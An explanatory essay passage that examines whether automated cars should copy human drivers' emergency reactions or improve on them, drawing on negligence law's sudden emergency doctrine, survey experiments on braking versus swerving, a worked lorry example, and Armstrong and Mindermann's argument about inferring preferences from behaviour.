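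Under that list, a car must do more than react quickly. In a case like Santa Monica, an assessor could ask whether the car should have anticipated a child between the queuing cars. A test with NIEON doesn't cover that question. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version of the list for lane-keeping systems, in which the standard is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

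Some respondents to earlier British consultations wanted a standard above that of a careful and competent driver, since machines can do things people can't. The government rejected this in its draft, arguing that nobody has a measurable definition of a higher standard and that extra requirements would delay cars that could already make the roads safer. A car may still exceed the standard, and the government accepts in the consultation that automated vehicles will sometimes drive in ways that look and feel different from human driving.

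Judging cars by behaviour could nevertheless discourage some improvements. Respondents named smooth driving without harsh braking as one sign of a careful driver. That makes sense in ordinary traffic, where a driver who often brakes hard has probably failed to look ahead. But an assessor who marked down every harsh stop would also penalise a car for braking sooner and harder in an emergency than a person could.

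## The arguments for copying people and for improving on them

Testing can show that a car which brakes earlier than people do has fewer crashes, but it can't settle who should bear the remaining risk or whether a manufacturer may defend a mistake by pointing out that people make it too. The arguments on these questions apply better to some parts of a reaction, such as its timing, force or direction, than to others. If a driver brakes late and stays in the lane, for example, a good reason for the car to stay in the lane too may not be a reason for it to brake as late.

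### Other people expect human reactions

One case for copying people rests on everyone else on the road.

1. *Road users avoid many crashes by anticipating each other.* Few people would dispute this. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes a standard called roadmanship, under which an automated car should be easy to anticipate as well as safe. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, propose a framework called Drivership for judging the behaviour of human and automated drivers.

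2. *What they anticipate is a human reaction.* Drivers have practised around people who take about a second to react and press the brake gradually. But they can also learn what to expect from a new kind of vehicle, especially one they can recognise by the sensors on its roof. What they learn may be unwelcome, since pedestrians who know that a car will always stop may walk out in front of it. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, object that this prediction overlooks other people's disapproval, which could discourage jaywalking even when the car is sure to stop.

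3. *So a reaction that no person would have will cause some new crashes.* This is probably true of harder braking. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h and the driver behind brakes at 6 metres per second squared. That driver needs 4 metres more room, or about 0.3 seconds of following distance, if the car in front brakes at 8 instead of 6. A driver who left just enough room for the gentler stop will hit the car in front. Patrick Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, makes a similar point. Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, argues that with a wet road or a tailgater it may be safer to steer round an obstacle, or drive over a small one, than to brake hard. However, a car that brakes earlier with ordinary force adds nothing to the gap the driver behind needs.

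4. *The new crashes do more harm than the better reaction prevents.* The available evidence points the other way, at least for braking. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars less often than into human-driven cars. Someone could get the opposite impression from the same figures, because these crashes made up 20% of Waymo's total, compared with roughly 11% for human drivers. That is only because Waymo's other crashes fell even further. The figures cover all kinds of driving, so they say little about the rare occasions when a car brakes as hard as it can. They say nothing about unusual swerves, which would surprise people more.

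### Values that nobody has written down

Copying may also preserve something that designers would leave out of an explicit objective.

1. *A good emergency reaction depends on values as well as physics.* Lin's example is a deer on the road. The driver may hit it, brake in front of a lorry, turn into a ditch or cross into oncoming traffic, and the best choice depends partly on how many people are in each vehicle. Programmers have to give each outcome a cost, and Lin points out that no scientific measurement will tell them what it should be.

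2. *Nobody has written those values down in full.* The cost weights discussed earlier support this premise, since a modest change in one of them turned a swerve into braking. A designer could reply that a car doesn't need a complete theory of value, because in most conflicts it only has to avoid hitting anything. But the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had a sensible rule about clearing the lane, and its designers had not allowed for a person trapped underneath.

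3. *People's reactions express those values.* Some researchers think so. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* quotes the view that ethical decision-making in a machine "should be based on human decisions made in the same context". Yet an emergency is where a person's values have the least influence on what they do. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair describe the bad reactions behind many crashes as mostly fast and emotional. A driver who swerves towards a cyclist may care a great deal about cyclists and simply not have seen one.

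Recorded choices may also express preferences that a society refuses to build into machines. Germany's ethical guidelines for automated driving rule out choosing between victims by age. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, the interviewer objects that most drivers would probably hit an older person rather than a child. The interviewee replies that programming a system for future cases differs from a person's choice in the moment.

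A supporter of copying can accept all this and look for the values in what people do when they aren't rushed. People show concern for others when they slow down near a school or leave room for a cyclist. Half an hour of ordinary human driving made one self-taught policy much safer. The argument therefore supports copying how people approach danger much more strongly than copying how they escape from it.

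### Failures that people can recognise

A third case for copying concerns what happens after a failure, when somebody has to explain it and decide who is responsible.

1. *People can foresee and judge a human-like failure more easily than a strange one.* Everyone who drives knows that people brake late when they are tired or look away. Nobody had comparable experience to warn them that a car might discard a pedestrian's recorded movement each time it reclassified her, as Uber's did.

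2. *A car that copies people will fail in human-like ways.* This premise is doubtful for emergencies, where recordings are scarce. The imitation-trained planners in NeuroNCAP drove into vehicles they had detected, which people rarely do with their eyes open.

3. *Courts already have a standard for human driving, and should be able to use it.* Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, give this idea a legal form. They propose that legislatures create a category called the "computer driver" and hold it to the duty of care that a human driver owes. An injured person could then claim that the car drove negligently, and the manufacturer would answer for it. The claim would not require an expensive dispute about what was wrong with the software. They also want to keep responsibility for liability rules with US states, which already regulate drivers, instead of letting it pass to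 the federal government, which regulates equipment.

Under the proposal, a court would compare the car's conduct with that of a careful person. Despite the proposal's title, the car would not have to learn by imitation, and one that had never been trained on recordings of human driving could pass. This sets a human benchmark, which a car could exceed.

In a separate paper, Koopman and Widen argue that a car needs more than a good average safety record to be acceptably safe. It must present less risk than human drivers in comparable conditions, but it must also meet other requirements, such as avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. On this view, preventing a thousand crashes does not excuse a crash that a careful driver would have avoided.

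### Limits that machines don't have

The basic argument for improving on people starts from the difference between a human body and a car.

1. *Many human errors come from limits that the machine lacks.* The delays of foot and eye described earlier are examples. A car does have limits of its own, including processing delays and false alarms. Some human delay also has a purpose, as when a driver waits to see which side of an oncoming car will be clear. Removing a limit therefore helps only if the machine uses the time it gains well.

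2. *Few people would defend those errors on reflection.* Nobody would ask a manufacturer to add a fifth of a second so that the car could move an imaginary foot. People may well defend a choice of manoeuvre, however, even one that looks worse in a calculation of expected harm.

3. *A designer has no reason to keep an error that nobody would defend, unless other people rely on it.* The exception lets the argument from predictability back in, but only where somebody can show the reliance. A following driver may rely on moderate braking. It is hard to see who relies on the car in front noticing a hazard late.

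4. *Designers can tell when they have removed an error.* For timing, they usually can, by running the same conflict with a shorter delay and comparing the impacts. A new manoeuvre is harder to assess, because its result depends on how other people respond and on who happens to be standing where the car goes.

### When lack of time is an excuse

People often forgive a driver who reacts badly in an instant. Whether a machine could be forgiven in the same way depends on what the law excuses, which is less than many people assume.

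Under negligence law, a driver is at fault for taking less care than a reasonably careful person would have. Courts use the sudden emergency doctrine to apply this test to someone who had to act at once. Dog Bite Law's *Sudden Emergency Doctrine* traces it to an 1816 English case, *Jones v. Boyce*, in which a passenger broke a leg jumping from a coach that seemed about to overturn. The passenger won even though the coach stayed upright.

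A modern version appears in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 452. Sudden Emergency* (2025), an instruction that judges read to juries. The person who relies on the doctrine has to prove three things:

- There was a sudden and unexpected emergency in which someone was, or appeared to be, in immediate danger of injury.
- That person did not cause the emergency.
- That person acted as a reasonably careful person would have acted in similar circumstances, even if another course later looks safer.

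Under North Carolina's jury instruction, in N.C.P.I.-Civil's *Negligence Issue* (2022), a person facing an emergency need not use the same judgment as someone with more time to decide.

The doctrine protects a reasonable choice that turned out badly, but it doesn't protect every panicked choice or help a driver who created the danger. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that Dog Bite Law quotes, treats an emergency as one factor in deciding whether a choice was reasonable. It adds that someone who reacts faultlessly can still be liable for causing the emergency.

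Some courts doubt that juries need a separate instruction on emergencies. The Colorado Supreme Court abolished it in 2013 in *Bedor v. Johnson*. According to the law firm Hall Evans (2013), the court reasoned that the ordinary standard of care already takes account of the circumstances, and that the instruction could make jurors think a lower standard applied.

In *Myhaver v. Knutson*, summarised by PastPaperHero, Arizona's supreme court kept the instruction but discouraged its use. The case resembles the one with the drifting car. A driver swerved into oncoming traffic to avoid what looked like a head-on collision that somebody else had caused, and won because there was no proof of earlier negligence.

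With the doctrine stated accurately, the argument from excuse runs as follows.

1. *Courts do not blame a driver for a reasonable mistake in a sudden emergency, because the driver had no time to think.* This is fair as long as "reasonable" stays in the sentence. A reaction that no careful person would have had gets no protection, so a machine that copied it would have nothing to inherit.

2. *The people who design an automated car do have time to think.* Lin makes this the main difference between a driver and a programmer. A driver startled by a small animal may swerve into oncoming traffic and kill a family, and Lin thinks a prosecution would be unlikely, because the driver had no forethought or bad intent. Programmers and manufacturers decide without urgency, and so take on a responsibility to do better than people's reflexes. In a radio interview published by Stanford CIS, Stanford's Center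 for Internet and Society, Lin describes their work as "pre-scripting the accident". Chris Gerdes, then chief technology officer of the US Department of Transportation, similarly told Fortune (2016) that self-driving cars shift error from the driver to the programmer.

Lin sometimes puts the contrast too strongly. Slaw's *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident?* quotes an educational video in which Lin says that a programmed swerve "looks more like premeditated homicide". Premeditated homicide involves an intention to kill. A designer who accepts a small risk to unknown people is closer to an engineer who sets a speed limit, and the natural complaint against either for a bad decision is carelessness.

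A better objection to the premise is that perhaps nobody at the company decided how a learned policy would react in this particular conflict, or even imagined the conflict. But designers choose the training data, the objective and the tests, so they are responsible for the kinds of emergency they could have foreseen and staged, such as a stopped vehicle. Their extra time would have been of little use for a truly unprecedented emergency. Responsibility is clearest for Uber's one-second delay, because its developers knew about it and added it on purpose.

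3. *Someone who had time to think cannot plead that there was none.* Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, a manufacturer might try to plead it anyway. If the law treats the car as a driver, a court could ask what a careful person would have done in those two seconds, and a car that braked after an ordinary human delay might pass. That would settle only the claim of negligent driving. In the United States an injured person can also claim that the product had a defective design, and that a safer one was available. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, conclude from earlier cases about vehicles that manufacturers are right to worry about how juries will treat them.

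4. *So a designer who leaves a human error in the car needs some other defence.* Philosophers distinguish an excuse, which accepts that an action was wrong but denies that the person is to blame, from a justification, which denies that the action was wrong. Without the excuse, the designer can still offer a justification. Someone who limits the force of braking because a lorry is close behind has one, provided that the evidence about following vehicles supports it. Someone who keeps a late reaction because it was in the recordings has neither.

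### A stopped lorry and a pavement

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 70 km/h when the van ahead changes lanes and reveals a lorry standing 26 metres away. Oncoming traffic fills the lane on one side, and people may be walking on the pavement (sidewalk) on the other. Braking to a stop at 8 metres per second squared takes 23.6 metres of road, and moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 17.4 metres. An attentive person might respond after one second and the car after 0.3 seconds.

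| Response | Attentive person | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Hits the lorry at about 60 km/h | Hits the lorry at about 27 km/h |
| Swerve onto the pavement | Too late to miss the lorry | Misses the lorry, but mounts the pavement at nearly 70 km/h |

The arguments for copying people don't justify reproducing the person's delay in braking. Braking sooner cuts the energy of the impact to about a fifth, and no human value is lost. A driver close behind might affect how hard the car should brake, but not whether it should wait.

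The faster response also lets the car avoid the lorry by swerving. An attentive driver with a one-second delay could not have done this, so the recordings contain no successful swerve in this situation for a copy to learn from. The designers must decide whether the car may swerve onto the pavement. Suppose the 27 km/h crash would do 2% as much harm as hitting somebody at 70 km/h (an invented figure). Swerving then has the lower expected harm only if the chance of hitting someone is below 2%. The car's sensors might be able to establish that on a long, empty pavement, but probably not next to a row of shop doors.

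The argument from excuse also depends on how closely the car was following the van before the lorry appeared. The lorry appeared 26 metres ahead, so the car must have been less than 1.4 seconds behind the van. A court could find that the car helped to cause the emergency, in which case the doctrine would not excuse a human driver either. At a gap of two seconds, the lorry would have appeared at least 39 metres ahead, and the car could have stopped with more than 9 metres to spare.

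Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, put a similar choice to 1,638 people in two experiments. A Society for Risk Analysis press release, *To crash or swerve?* (2018), describes the design. In the first experiment, 872 people recruited online read about a car with a pedestrian suddenly in its path. The car could brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and risk hitting a bystander on the sidewalk. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the chance of hitting the bystander was 50% or unknown.

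The transport research group Mobility Lab reports a result that the press release omits, for cases in which staying was the riskier option. Together, the two accounts give this picture:

| Chance of hitting the pedestrian by staying | Chance of hitting the bystander by swerving | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | Nobody chose to swerve |
| 50% | 50% | Staying was more acceptable |
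| 80% | 50% | 66% chose to swerve for an automated car, 75% for a human driver |
| 20%, 50% or 80% | Unknown | About 70% chose to stay |

The press release also reports that more than 85% preferred staying in the lane, but that figure can't apply to the third row if Mobility Lab is right. Meder and colleagues' own summary supports Mobility Lab, since they write that preferences varied considerably with the stated probabilities. People treated braking in the lane as a sensible default, and most gave it up when they knew that swerving was safer.

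In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car's choice after learning what had happened. If the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome made no difference to what they thought it should have done. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred the swerve when it hit no one, but fewer than 20% did when it ended in a collision. The chances of a collision were the same in both cases, so the difference is due to hindsight, and a manufacturer whose cars swerve should expect people to judge failed swerves by their results.

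These were written scenarios, and both put a pedestrian at risk whichever way the car went. In the lorry case, staying in lane mainly endangers the car's passengers, who have belts and airbags and chose to travel. That should make braking even more attractive, though perhaps not to buyers. In earlier work by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, cited in the press release, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but wanted their own car to put its passengers first.

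### What a person would choose with time to think

The people in Meder and colleagues' experiments were not in a real emergency, so their answers are evidence for a middle position, that a machine should copy what a person would choose after careful thought. This would keep the person's values while removing errors caused by haste. It is partly feasible, at least in chess, where a model trained on human games blundered less when researchers gave it a clock reading that showed plenty of time.

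In the lorry case, people usually choose the same manoeuvre whether they are hurried or have time to think. Surprised drivers mostly brake in their lane, and most people who think it over approve of braking unless they know that swerving is safer. The machine's quicker response makes much more difference here than time to think does.

The middle position, asking people for their considered choice, also requires telling them what the car can detect and how quickly it can act. Otherwise, a person who imagines being at the wheel will imagine a human reaction time, and may conclude that there is no chance of missing the lorry. With that information, people would be choosing between the machine's options and contributing mainly their view of which risks are acceptable. This is close to writing an explicit objective with weights taken from the public.

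People also disagree about whether a machine should behave like a driver. Mobility Lab's figures suggest that people are slightly more reluctant to accept swerving by an automated car than by a human driver. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* set pedestrians against car occupants and found a different pattern. Swerving by a self-driving car became more acceptable once two lives were at risk against one. For a human driver, acceptability rose only at three or four against one, depending on whether participants took the viewpoint of an occupant, an observer or a pedestrian. The studies used different scenarios, and neither gives designers a stable rule for how much more readily a machine should swerve than a person.

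Several researchers therefore favour a "hybrid" method, which *Goodness behind a wheel* describes as combining the public's moral intuitions with expert judgment. Experts could correct factual mistakes, such as a belief that swerving always takes longer than braking, but they have no similar authority to decide how much risk a pedestrian should bear to protect a passenger.

### Separating what people want from how they fail

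It would be convenient if a system could work all this out from recordings, by inferring what drivers want and then pursuing it without their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot supply the answer. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and contains every bias and limit. Together these produce the person's policy:

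*p*(*R*) = π

An observer can learn a person's policy π, but many combinations of a planner *p* and a reward function *R* produce it. For example, many combinations would make drivers always brake 1.3 seconds after an oncoming car begins to drift.

| What drivers want | How they plan | What a machine serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid a crash | Slowly, taking 1.3 seconds to respond | Brake at once |
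| To avoid a crash, but not to brake for a false alarm | Quickly, then waiting half a second on purpose | Wait half a second, then brake |
| To crash | So badly that they always choose what they want least | Accelerate |

All three explanations fit every recording, and more recordings wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, and even then, for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

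Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd explanations are very short because they are built directly from the behaviour, π. In one, the person wants nothing and just follows π. In another, the person's only wish is to do whatever π prescribes, so every action is perfectly rational. And for any sensible explanation (*p*, *R*), where *p* is how the person plans and *R* is what they want, there is another, (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person wants the opposite and plans in reverse. It is about as simple, since it adds only two minus signs.

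One weak point is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it informally, mainly by describing how intricate human biases are. But human behaviour is intricate too, and an account of real wants and real biases could be the shortest way to generate it. Simplicity would then favour the sensible explanation. It would also count slightly against the twin, because the usual formula halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, although no driving data could widen that margin.

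Another objection is that the same argument would make physics impossible, since physicists could also invent absurd laws that fit every observation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, answers that choosing between two physical theories with identical predictions has no practical effect, whereas choosing between sets of preferences does, because a machine acts on the set it adopts. In the table, the first two explanations predict the same human braking but lead to cars that brake half a second apart.

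The more practical reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend, is to add what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about which of each other's choices are irrational. But one assumption used in many methods, that people choose well apart from random slips, fails when most people err in the same direction. If it were applied to drivers who press the brake moderately and pause, the conclusion would be that they like moderate braking.

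Some assumptions about what drivers want are hardly controversial. Drivers do not want to crash, and they do not want the delay while a foot moves to the brake, so researchers can measure that delay and leave it out. It is harder to say what people want when a car must hit a pedestrian or sacrifice its passenger. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* asked people to make that choice. Among participants who took neither side and had time to deliberate, 38.1% sacrificed the pedestrian when the car would hit the pedestrian by default, compared with 29.1% when the car had to steer to do so. An engineer could treat that difference as a bias towards inaction and remove it, or as a conviction that steering into somebody is worse than failing to steer away, and build it in.

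The middle position also makes a normative assumption, that what people choose when they have time to think is what they value. This is more plausible than assuming the same of a reflex, and it would let designers leave out much of the delay in human reactions. But two people who have thought for an hour about swerving onto the pavement can still disagree, and the designers then have to decide whose answer the car will use.
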